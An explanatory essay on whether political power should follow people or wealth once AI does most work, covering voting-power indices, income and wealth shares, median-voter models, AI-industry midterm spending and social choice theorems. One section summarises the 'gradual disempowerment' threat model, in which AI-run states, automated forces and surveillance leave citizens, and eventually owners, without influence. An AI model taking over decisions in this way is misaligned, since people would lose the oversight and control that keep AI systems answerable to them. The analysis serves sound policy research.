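# One person, one vote or votes by wealth: distributing political power in an economy run by AI

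## What does it mean for votes to follow people or money?

Any group that votes must decide how many votes each member gets. Under one person, one vote, every eligible person gets the same number, whatever they own. Under wealth-weighted voting, a person's votes increase with their money, which may be measured by the taxes they pay, their shares in a company or their digital tokens in an online organisation. Most countries use the first rule to choose their governments, while most companies use the second to choose their directors. Few people see a contradiction in this, because companies and countries do different things.

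Artificial intelligence makes it less clear where each rule should apply. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do nearly all the work people do. Most adults now live on wages, their own or a relative's. If AGI did the work, most income would go to whoever owned the machines, and ordinary voters might lose the economic leverage that helps give an equal vote its force. One response is that political power should then follow ownership, since the owners would be paying for nearly everything. The opposite is that people who own little would need the equal vote more than ever.

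### An election and a shareholders' meeting

In a national election a billionaire and a bus driver each cast one ballot, and the two ballots count equally. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, appears in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Right to take part in public affairs* and entitles every citizen to vote in elections by "universal and equal suffrage". The UN's official commentary on that article states that "The principle of one person, one vote must apply" and that one elector's vote should equal another's within whatever electoral system a state uses. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, includes the "one person, one vote" passage in its collection of election standards. A country still has to decide who is eligible, and the treaty's guarantee covers citizens, so a resident foreigner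 may pay taxes for decades without a vote.

At a shareholders' meeting, people have votes in proportion to the shares they own. Someone with 300 of a company's 1,000 shares casts 300 votes, and someone with one share casts one. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code gives stockholders one vote per share unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

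Company charters often give some shares more votes than others, so a holder's share of the votes can be much larger than their share of the money invested. At Bumble, the dating-app company, each share carried one vote, but a share belonging to a "Principal Stockholder" carried ten. The Delaware judge Laster explained in a ruling on the charter that only two holders had that status, the founder Whitney Wolfe Herd and the investment firm Blackstone. If only one holder had ten votes per share and owned a tenth of the shares, that holder would cast about 53% of the votes.

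Companies also use the equal rule. Geronimo (2017), in *De Facto Control*, a legal study of shareholder voting in the Philippines, notes that each director there has one vote at board meetings by default, even if their backer owns most of the company. Members of non-stock corporations, which have no shareholders, also get one vote each unless the by-laws set a different rule.

### Four places where the choice arises

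The state is the oldest of these institutions. Its decisions bind everyone on its territory, including people who would rather not take part, and leaving is hard. Equal votes are now the norm, though some earlier governments used tax-weighted suffrage, which gave more votes to people who paid more tax.

Votes also follow money in a company that builds AI. Its shareholders normally vote in proportion to their shares, and they elect the directors who oversee what the company builds and the terms on which it sells. At most companies this is not much of a concern, because dissatisfied customers can buy elsewhere. But if one company's systems did a large part of a country's work, people outside the company could not easily avoid the effects of its decisions, and they would have no vote at the shareholders' meeting.

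Online organisations face the same choice with fewer inherited rules. Many use token voting, in which a member's votes are proportional to the digital tokens they hold. A practical reason is that software can count tokens easily but cannot determine whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one.

The last, less familiar arena is the development of AI systems. Developers shape how a system behaves through written principles and training on human judgements about which answers are better, and somebody's values go into both. A developer could consult a sample of the public and weigh everyone's views equally, give more weight to paying customers, or follow the wishes of the company's owners. This choice distributes influence over a system that may deal with millions of people, so the same two principles apply even without an election.

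### Legal votes and informal influence

Voting rules determine only how much each person's vote counts. People also gain political power through donations, lobbying, media ownership and threats to move investment elsewhere. This informal influence can be very unequal even where every vote has the same weight. In *Political Inequality*, the economist Cagé (2023) describes democracies as drifting from "one person, one vote" towards "one euro, one vote".

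Cagé finds that political donations are concentrated even in countries with strict rules. In the United States, where the rules are loose, the top 0.01% of the voting-age population supplied 15.5% of campaign contributions in 1980 and 46.3% in 2018. France limits a person's gifts to €7,500 a year for parties and €4,600 for campaigns, yet the top tenth of households by income gave 51.5% of the money between 2013 and 2021, while receiving 31.2% of income. In South Korea, which also caps donations, the top tenth gave 57.7%.

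These figures measure shares of donations, not how much influence over policy the donations buy. Cagé reviews two accounts of why rich people give. The first is that they enjoy taking part in politics and give as they might to a favourite cause. The second is that they are investing, either to help a like-minded candidate win or to obtain access and favourable laws. Donors are deliberately buying influence only in the second account, though the money pays for somebody's campaign in both.

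Cagé also reports that poorer citizens are less likely to vote than richer ones, so the rich can cast a disproportionate share of the votes even when each person has one vote.

Wealth-weighted voting would give the rich a legal advantage on top of the informal one they already have. A defender might argue that it would at least make the existing advantage visible, but that would be true only if the legal votes replaced the informal influence. The voting rule itself would not stop a large shareholder from also funding a campaign.

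### Why voting weight is not voting power

Voting weight is the number or share of votes a person may cast, while voting power is how often those votes change the result. Estimating a person's power from their weight can lead to large errors.

Geronimo gives an example in which three shareholders hold 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes, and a motion needs 51% to pass. The largest holder needs the support of one other shareholder, and either is enough. The two smaller holders together reach only 50%, so each can help pass a motion only by joining the largest. They are therefore equally powerful, although one has forty-nine times the votes of the other.

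The Banzhaf index turns this kind of reasoning into a number. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965, though the British scientist Lionel Penrose had reached the same idea in 1946. The method lists every group of voters with enough votes to pass a motion, and marks a member as decisive if the group would lose without them. A voter's index is their share of all the marks.

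Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a motion needs more than 50 to pass. Seven groups can win:

| Group voting yes | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | none |

Of the twelve marks in the last column, A has five, B and C have three each, and D has one. B's ten extra votes give it no more power than C, because C could turn a defeat into a victory wherever B could. A can win with either B or C, but without A, B and C need each other and D to win.

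If the holdings change to 51, 17, 16 and 16, the largest holder can pass any motion alone, and the other three cannot pass one without its support. There are eight winning groups, and the largest holder is decisive in all of them. The other three own 49% of the votes but are decisive in none of the groups, so they have no voting power.

This can happen in public bodies too. Banzhaf's own target was the county board of Nassau County, New York, whose members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. He took 16 as the number needed to win. Any two of the three biggest members could reach it, and the three smallest could never make a difference to anything. (He had misunderstood the board's actual rules, but the arithmetic of his example is sound.)

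A shareholder's power depends as much on the threshold for passing a motion as on the size of each holding. In another of Geronimo's cases, three shareholders have 60%, 20% and 20% of the votes, and a motion needs 81%. The largest holder and one other reach only 80%, so all three must agree and each has equal power. Someone designing a wealth-weighted system could use a high threshold to protect small holders, but any one of them could then block a decision.

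A serious weakness of the index is that it treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, when real voters often side with their friends, their party or others who share their interests. If A and D in the table always voted together, they would act as a single holder of 50 votes, and B and C could pass nothing without them. The index is best read as a description of the rules before anyone knows who agrees with whom.

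Blocs also matter under one person, one vote. If six members of a ten-member board always vote together, the other four lose every contested vote, even though all ten votes carry equal weight.

### How much income goes to owners

The capital share is the part of a country's income that goes to owners as profits, dividends, rent and interest. The labour share is the part that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes the balance between them as an indicator of which side has more power.

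*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the best-known measure of the American labour share at around 63% for much of the late twentieth century. It has since fallen to 52.8%, the latest official figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimates the global share at 52.3%, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*.

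Owners receive only part of the income that does not go to employees. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation, a think-tank, breaks down American gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Of each dollar, employees received 50.4 cents. After-tax profits, interest and rent came to nearly 17 cents. Another 17 cents or so covered wear on buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents went in taxes on production, imports and company profits. The remaining 6.7 cents went to people who run their own businesses, and nobody can say exactly how much of that is pay rather than a return on their investment.

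Once DiSalvo and York subtract depreciation and taxes, capital's share is between 22.6% and 31.7%, depending on how they classify business owners' income. This after-tax share is a much better guide to what owners receive. The share has still risen, since by the lower measure it was about 13% in the late 1940s and 17% in 2000.

AI explains little of this so far. DiSalvo and York date the largest jump to 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools came out, and the New York Fed researchers find that the latest fall in the labour share resembles those around earlier recessions. Axios reports, however, that some researchers already see AI holding down pay. AGI might bring a larger shift, which would add to the one these figures show.

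### How unequally people hold wealth

If votes followed wealth, the result would depend on who has it. The usual summary is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person in a large population owns everything. To calculate it, take the gap in wealth between every possible pair of people, average those gaps, and divide by twice the average wealth. In symbols, for n people with wealth x₁ to xₙ and average wealth μ:

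G = (1 / 2n²μ) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The Gini coefficient is 0.25 for holdings of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and 0.265 for holdings of 51, 17, 16 and 16. The two groups are almost equally unequal by this measure, but if votes are weighted by wealth, the person holding 51 in the second group has a majority and therefore all the voting power. A Gini coefficient is a fair measure of how unequal voting weights would be under a wealth-weighted rule, but it does not reliably predict who would win.

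Real wealth is far more concentrated than in either example. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), in which the Swiss bank estimates private wealth in 56 markets, gives the United States a Gini coefficient of 0.77 for 2025. Russia is at 0.82, mainland China at 0.60, the United Kingdom at 0.59 and Slovakia, the most equal of the 56, at 0.38. Rich and poor countries can both have high coefficients, as Sweden and India do at 0.74. Fortune (2026) reports from the same data that American wealth averages $696,277 per adult, while the median, the wealth of the person in the middle, is $68,998. These figures imply that two American adults picked at random differ in wealth by more than a million dollars on average.

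The richest tenth of the world's adults own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*. The top 1% alone own 37%. In the United States, the top 1% of households held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, which CBS News reports is the highest share since records began in 1989.

Shareholder records are the closest thing to a list of who would vote in an economy run by its owners, and Americans hold shares even more unequally than wealth in general. The poorer half of households held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). A companion series puts the next 40% at 11.6%, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.

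If votes followed those shares and a simple majority decided, the richest tenth could pass anything it agreed on, and the other nine-tenths of households would have no voting power. But rich households do not all agree. If they split into two camps with 45% and 42% of the votes, the other households could decide the outcome by voting their 13% together, and all three blocs would have equal power on the Banzhaf index.

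## Would an equal vote keep its force when AI does most of the work?

Under one person, one vote, the richest tenth of American households have roughly a tenth of the votes but own about 87% of the shares. The other nine-tenths could outvote them on any tax. Economists have a standard model of what voters in that position should do, but the policies of real governments match its predictions only loosely.

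### The median-voter model

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, two American economists, published the best-known version in 1981. In it, everyone pays the same percentage of their income in tax, and the government divides the money equally. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay, so they want a tax, while people with above-average incomes want none. But people work less when they keep less of what they earn, leaving less to divide, so even a poor voter wants a limit on the rate.

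When voters compare tax rates two at a time, the rate the median voter prefers beats every other, because the median voter would join everyone richer to vote down a higher rate and everyone poorer to vote down a lower one.

A simplified version shows what determines that rate. Write y for a voter's income, ȳ for the average income and t for the tax rate, and suppose that the waste from taxation grows with the square of the rate. A number c says how wasteful taxation is. The voter ends up with

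(1 − t)y + tȳ − (c/2)t²ȳ

and does best when

t = (1 − y/ȳ) / c

Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, and c is 1. The average is 50 and the median is 30, so the median voter wants a rate of 40%. If the top income rises to 250 and the others stay the same, the average becomes 70 and the median voter wants 57%. More inequality leads to more redistribution, even if voters care only about their own income.

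The model is encouraging for people who would own little in an AGI economy, because it implies that an equal vote would be worth more to most people than it has ever been. If wages nearly disappeared, the median voter's income before transfers would be a small fraction of the average, and with c at 1 the winning tax rate would be close to 100%.

But the United States has more unequal incomes before tax than Europe does, and it redistributes less. Something is missing from the model.

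### One dollar, one vote

In *One Dollar, One Vote*, Karabarbounis (2010) looked for the missing part in data on 14 rich countries from 1975 to 2001. He suspected that a single measure of inequality left out too much. In the early 1980s, Sweden and the United States had almost the same Gini coefficient for income before taxes and benefits (0.463 and 0.464). But an American worker at the 90th percentile of pay earned 3.79 times as much as one at the 10th, while in Sweden the ratio was 2.05.

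He therefore tracked full-time workers at the 90th, 50th and 10th percentiles and compared the pay of each with the average. He measured redistribution by public social spending as a share of GDP, which covers pensions, health care, unemployment benefits and similar programmes. He compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything that stays fixed within a country, such as a long-standing electoral system. He also controlled for shocks that hit every country in the same years. He matched spending in each three-year period with pay in the period before, to reduce the risk that the spending had caused the inequality.

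| Workers whose pay rises by 10% relative to the average | Elasticity of social spending | Change in social spending, in percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile (rich) | −1.06 | −2.25 |
| 50th percentile (median) | −1.44 | −3.05 |
| 10th percentile (poor) | 1.01 | +2.14 |

An elasticity here is the percentage change in spending associated with a 1% change in relative pay. The last column uses the sample's average spending, 21.21% of GDP, as its baseline.

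Meltzer and Richard would predict the result for the median, since a median voter whose income is closer to the average gains less from redistribution. The other two results are harder to explain if the median voter decides everything. Social spending went up when the poor earned more, although people generally want less redistribution as they get richer, and it went down when the rich earned more.

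Karabarbounis calls this pattern "one dollar, one vote": policy moves towards what a group wants as that group's income rises relative to the average. Poor people want the most redistribution, so if extra income gives them more influence, spending on it should rise. He found a likely reason why income brings influence in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Across 14 kinds of political activity, such as signing petitions and belonging to a union, people with higher incomes took part more, and extra income made the most difference among the poor. Rich people can also give money to campaigns.

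He then used the estimates to compare the United States with four European countries between 1980 and 2001. Social spending grew about 2.7% more in Europe. America's poor had fallen further behind the average than Europe's, which on his estimates would have widened the spending gap by 15.9%. America's median worker had fallen behind too, which would have narrowed it by 15.4%. These effects nearly cancel, and the remaining 3.4% comes from the rich, who pulled slightly further ahead in America and lost ground in Europe.

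The estimate for the rich is the least reliable of the three. When Karabarbounis allowed for the fact that a country's spending changes slowly, the estimate lost statistical significance under one method and switched sign under another. The results could also arise without any shift in political power. The median voter might choose to tax less because taxing a richer top group wastes more, or might feel closer to the poor when the gap between them narrows. The data also cover only pay, leaving out profits, dividends and rent, which would be most of the income in an economy run by AI.

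### Whose wishes become policy

To test the influence of the rich, the political scientist Martin Gilens collected American survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. When income groups disagreed, policy was more likely to follow the preferences of people with high incomes than those of people with middle or low incomes. Kenworthy (2026), in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, calls this some of the best evidence available.

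In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page put the preferences of the median citizen, the affluent and organised interest groups into one statistical model. They found that the affluent and the interest groups each had substantial influence, and the median citizen had almost none. The government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Many newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

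Critics thought this went much too far. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that the middle and the affluent agreed on about nine-tenths of the proposals. On the rest, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir argued that the two groups' opinions were so closely correlated that the model could have missed any influence the middle had. Gilens and Page replied that people have little power of their own if they get what they want only when richer people want it too.

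Both sides could be right about the past, but the reply matters more for the future. "Affluent" in these data means around the 90th percentile of income, because surveys reach too few of the very rich to study them. Most people at that level have good jobs, so they share the median voter's interest in wages. If AI took those jobs, they might side with everyone else against a much smaller group of owners whose influence nobody has measured well.

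Campaign donations have become much more concentrated since the 1970s, as Cagé's figures showed, and by 2024 the top 0.01% of American donors gave half of the total, according to Kenworthy. If influence simply followed money, the rich should have gained a lot of influence over that period. Yet in Gilens's data the influence gap between rich and poor was larger under Reagan and Clinton than under George W. Bush. The influence gap is also about the same size in equal countries as in unequal ones. This fits poorly with "one dollar, one vote", although Karabarbounis studied spending, not whose opinions matched policy. Kenworthy suggests that political money has diminishing returns, so fifty years ago the rich may already have had most of the influence it could buy. He adds that researchers have found very little evidence that donations and lobbying change policy, though the rich can use their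 money in other ways, such as funding think-tanks or buying newspapers.

### The AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 were a recent test of this question, because people who own or run AI companies spent heavily on them through super PACs. These are campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

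The money came from opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the president of OpenAI is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want tighter rules.

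The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little from the result.

After that the industry became cautious. Shortly before the general election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, according to Stan's figures, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the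 same day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

A high win rate would not have proved much either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, spreads small sums among candidates who are certain to win. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out. Fairshake had taken credit for his defeat in 2024.

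The same industry opposed the same man twice and got opposite results, so something other than its money probably mattered more. A likely explanation is the national swing toward Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats in 2026. Gage warns that this swing makes it hard to isolate the effect of any group's spending. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

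The results are still good evidence that money could not make an unpopular industry popular. They are weaker evidence about money's influence on laws, because a super PAC can also work by making politicians afraid that it will spend $10 million on advertising against them. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid now. The sums were also small compared with the fortunes behind them, and owners in an AGI economy could spend far more. And the voters who turned against the industry in 2026 still did work the economy needed.

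### Why elites shared the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that the elites of nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution, even though the new voters would use it to tax them.

In their model, the poor can take everything by revolting, but the revolt destroys a fraction μ of the economy. If the rich receive a share θ of income, the poor have 1 − θ without a revolt and 1 − μ after one. The poor therefore gain from a revolt when θ is greater than μ. If the rich take 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 40% of it, revolting would raise the poor's income from 40% to 60% of the original total.

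The rich could try to prevent a revolt by promising the poor money. But the poor can organise a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump, and the rich can break their promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing, because the poor can then set taxes in quiet years too. The rich can also choose repression, and in the model they do so when they would lose less from it than from democracy.

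In this model, AGI would make a revolt more tempting by raising θ. But an automated army could make a revolt hopeless and repression easy, and then no amount of inequality would force a concession.

Historians and economists have also offered explanations other than fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to compete by providing public goods, such as clean water, instead of doing favours for a few. This explanation is more hopeful, because an elite that benefits from a wide franchise has a reason to keep it. But some of the benefit came from having healthy workers, whom owners of machines would not need.

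States have also needed their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made governments more responsive. A country that wants educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

The argument about AI joins these histories together:

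1. States and elites shared power largely because they needed ordinary people, and feared them.
2. The same dependence still stands behind the vote. A government that ignored an election might face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to shoot.
3. AGI would do the work, produce the taxable income and run the security forces, so the dependence would end.
4. People could then go on voting while governments paid less and less attention to the result.

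The online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* illustrates the third step by arguing that people gain nothing from withdrawing labour no one wants, and that a robot army will not change sides out of sympathy.

### How people could lose influence without losing the vote

Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument. They think institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. The second influence may be larger, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

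AI could weaken three of the links between a state and its citizens. Taxes now give a government a reason to want productive citizens, but if most revenue came from AI profits, it would have less financial reason to educate them. Police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that mistreats people too badly risks a coup or a refusal to obey. Automated forces would remove that risk, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Finally, human officials can use discretion when they interpret and apply the law. If AI systems drafted laws and judged cases, citizens might find the law hard to understand without another AI system to explain it.

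An equal vote could lose its force without anyone plotting against democracy. A government might automate its army because a rival has done so, or its offices because machines are cheaper. Each decision could look sensible, and public services might well improve. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue and politicians still formally decide, but they rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and what existing law means. In the worse outcome, the state treats people as a nuisance and they struggle to keep basic freedoms.

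Companies could speed this up by spending their growing AI earnings on changing laws and public opinion in their favour, which would let them earn more still. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s Economic Peril*, describe a similar loop, in which inequality weakens democracy through elite influence and public discontent, and a weaker democracy adopts policies that increase inequality. Concentrated control inside AI companies would make matters worse, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even without it. They think the owners might eventually lose out too, as AI systems took over more decisions.

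Most of the evidence on this question is by analogy. The closest real cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can act more independently of the public and use their money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Norway doesn't fit this pattern easily, since it has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it has always needed its workers. Norway suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that does not come from wages, but no democracy has yet had an economy that needs almost no workers.

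*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If the change is slow, voters would have several elections to interrupt that progress. The ballot measures against data centres show that voters are sometimes willing to do so, although a country worried about a rival's army might be less willing to stop.

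### Would governments go on paying people they do not need?

Rich countries already support many people who do not work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, argue that it may be too fatalistic to fear that people who lose their jobs to AI would also lose their leverage, because nearly every developed country makes large transfers to disabled, destitute and elderly people, whose labour employers do not value much. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that governments already know how to get income to people without wages, since most Americans, including children, pensioners and carers, have no job at any given time. Better technology should make this easier to afford.

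This reply denies the argument's second step, that a person's claim on the state depends on the work they could withdraw. Trammell and Ho explain how the claim might last even if people had no work to withdraw. Today, when a rich person cheats on their taxes, other taxpayers fund the courts that make the cheat pay. Each taxpayer pays partly because the others would punish anyone who refused. Robot owners could make one another pay in the same way. But the arrangement would depend on what each owner expected the others to do, and a shock or a new bargain among them could end it.

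The people who receive transfers today also have a lot of support from people who work. Pensioners once had jobs, many of their children have jobs now, and most workers expect to grow old. Karabarbounis ran his analysis on pensions alone and found that they too rose when poor workers' pay rose relative to the average. Pensioners earn no wages, so their income may have depended partly on the political strength of people who did. This is only a correlation in 14 countries, but it is a reason not to treat pensions as proof that transfers can last without any support from workers.

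Bruenig's case is strongest on whether a welfare state could support everyone. The dispute is over whether governments will choose to do so, which his editor points out is a separate question. Some people would rather give citizens their own capital, so that citizens don't have to rely on each year's budget.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a broader reply from history, comparing today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly expected them to end in crisis. Wages are now much higher than in Marx's day and more people share political power, which the essay credits to liberal institutions such as property rights and democratic government. This explanation contradicts the argument's first step, or at least gives need and fear a smaller role. Kenworthy reports that democracies with a GDP per person above $10,000 have hardly ever collapsed, which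 supports this view.

But all this happened while factories and offices needed people. Higher wages and strong unions came from the industrial economy as well as from its laws, and the two influences are hard to separate in the historical record. *工人阶级自由主义* (汪, 2026), published in the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, puts more weight on conflict. It argues that workers won their rights through struggle and bargaining power, and have been losing that power since the 1980s. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* likewise argues that the people affected usually have to extract a new social contract from the powerful.

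汪's essay reviews a new book by Acemoglu, who proposes keeping workers necessary. Governments would use subsidies, taxes and training to favour AI that helps people do their jobs over AI that replaces them. This proposal rejects the third step, that automation will end the dependence. It could work as long as people with AI produce more than AI alone. Once AGI could do nearly everything more cheaply, a government would have to pay companies to keep people employed. The policy would then depend on the same voters' power that the jobs were supposed to protect.

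### If inequality no longer bought growth

Voters might also become more determined to reduce inequality. In *Inequality &lt;&gt; Democracy &lt;&gt; ASI*, frmsaul (2026) argues that democracies put up with inequality because voters believe it brings growth. Low taxes on capital are easier to defend if they encourage people to invest, and workers whose pensions are invested in shares get some of the benefit. (The benefit is small for the poorer half of American households, which own about 1% of the shares.) Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people. Once it did all the work and decided where to invest, making the owners richer would no longer make the economy grow faster. The essay predicts that voters would notice this and vote against inequality.

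This contradicts the fourth step, that governments would pay less attention to the vote. It also fits the median-voter model well. In the formula, c measures how much taxation wastes, mostly because people work and invest less when taxed. If machines did both regardless of the tax rate, c would fall. In the example with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, halving c to 0.5 raises the median voter's preferred tax rate from 40% to 80%.

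But the essay's subtitle is "Pick two", and a country could give up democracy and keep the inequality and the superintelligence. In the same example, the richest person loses a net 44 to redistribution when the tax rate is 40%, and 88 when it is 80%. The conditions that would make voters want much more redistribution would therefore also double the owners' incentive to prevent it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites weigh their loss from redistribution against the cost of repression, which automated police and soldiers would reduce.

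## When does unequal voting weight produce better decisions?

In the five-person example, a 40% tax would cost the richest person 44. The three poorest would gain 12, 8 and 4, and the second-richest would break even. Under one person, one vote, the tax passes by three votes to one. If people had votes in proportion to the money they stood to gain or lose, the richest person would defeat it by 44 to 24. A defender of wealth-weighted voting could call this the better result, because the tax would leave the group 20 poorer overall.

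Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, can make this dispute more precise. Its two best-known theorems have little bearing on whether votes should be equal. A less famous result gives a strong argument for unequal votes, weighted by each person's stake, meaning how much wellbeing they gain or lose. Money is often a poor measure of that stake.

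### What May's theorem proves

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Each voter can support option x, support option y or abstain. The conditions are:

- Decisiveness: every possible combination of votes produces a result, which may be x, y or a tie.
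- Anonymity: the result depends only on how many people vote each way, and not on who they are.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

*May's Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the proof with seven voters, of whom three support x, three support y and one abstains. If x won, neutrality would require y to win when all six supporters switched sides. But each option would still have three votes, so anonymity would require x to win again. The result must therefore be a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra vote for x makes x win, and any further votes keep it ahead.

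May's theorem assumes equal votes through its anonymity condition. Weighted majority rule among the shareholders with 51, 17, 16 and 16 votes always gives a result, treats the two options alike and responds to changes of mind in the right direction. It fails only anonymity. The theorem can therefore be used to justify majority rule to people who already accept equal votes, but it gives no reason to accept them.

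Fishburn (1973) gives a version that does not mention anonymity. It instead requires that if x is winning and one of its supporters switches to abstaining, the result can become a tie but not a win for y. Unequal weights can break this rule. If someone with three votes supports x, someone with one vote supports y and everyone else abstains, x wins. If the first person then abstains too, y wins. So this version also assumes equality, by limiting how much one person can change the result.

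May's anonymity condition also rules out some systems that most people would call equal. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Equitable Voting Rules* that many procedures violate it while giving all voters identical roles. Suppose nine voters are split into three districts of three, and whoever wins two districts wins the election. Four votes are enough if two fall in each of two districts, but not if three fall in one district and one in another. The result depends on who casts the votes, even though no voter has a better position than any other.

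### Arrow's theorem applies to weighted votes too

With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority would prefer another.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions in their modern form. A rule should turn any combination of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree. The ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. There should be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows. When there are more than two options,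 no rule meets all these conditions.

The theorem is no argument for giving some people more votes, although some people have concluded from it that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Its ban on dictators is much weaker than anonymity, since it would allow one person to hold 49% of the votes. Weighted votes can also produce cycles. If the three people above have 3, 2 and 2 votes, any two of them still form a majority, so the cycle is unchanged. Giving one of them 51% of the votes would end the cycle, but would make that person a dictator.

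Arrow's rules use only rankings, and ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. He thought it made no sense to add one person's wellbeing to another's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, a paper by a philosopher and an economist, show what becomes possible if such comparisons do make sense. Suppose the three options would give the same three people these levels of wellbeing:

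| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 5 |

If each person's vote is instead weighted by the difference the choice makes to them, A beats B by 7 to 3, because the first and third voters support A with weights of 5 and 2 and the second supports B with a weight of 3. B beats C by 6 to 3, and A beats C by 10 to 3. This removes the cycle, and the ranking matches the totals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this always happens if people vote in their own interests. Their proof also works if society gives extra importance to the wellbeing of the worst-off.

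The weights have to change from one pair of options to the next. The first voter has a weight of 5 when choosing between A and B, and 10 when choosing between A and C. A shareholder has the same number of votes on every question, so shareholder voting cannot remove cycles this way.

### The case for weighting votes by stake

The argument for unequal votes on a single yes-or-no question is that some voters have more at stake than others. Suppose each voter's wellbeing rises by the amount of their stake if their side wins and falls by the same amount if it loses. The answer that produces more wellbeing is then the one whose supporters have the larger total stake, and a majority rule that weights votes by stake chooses that answer.

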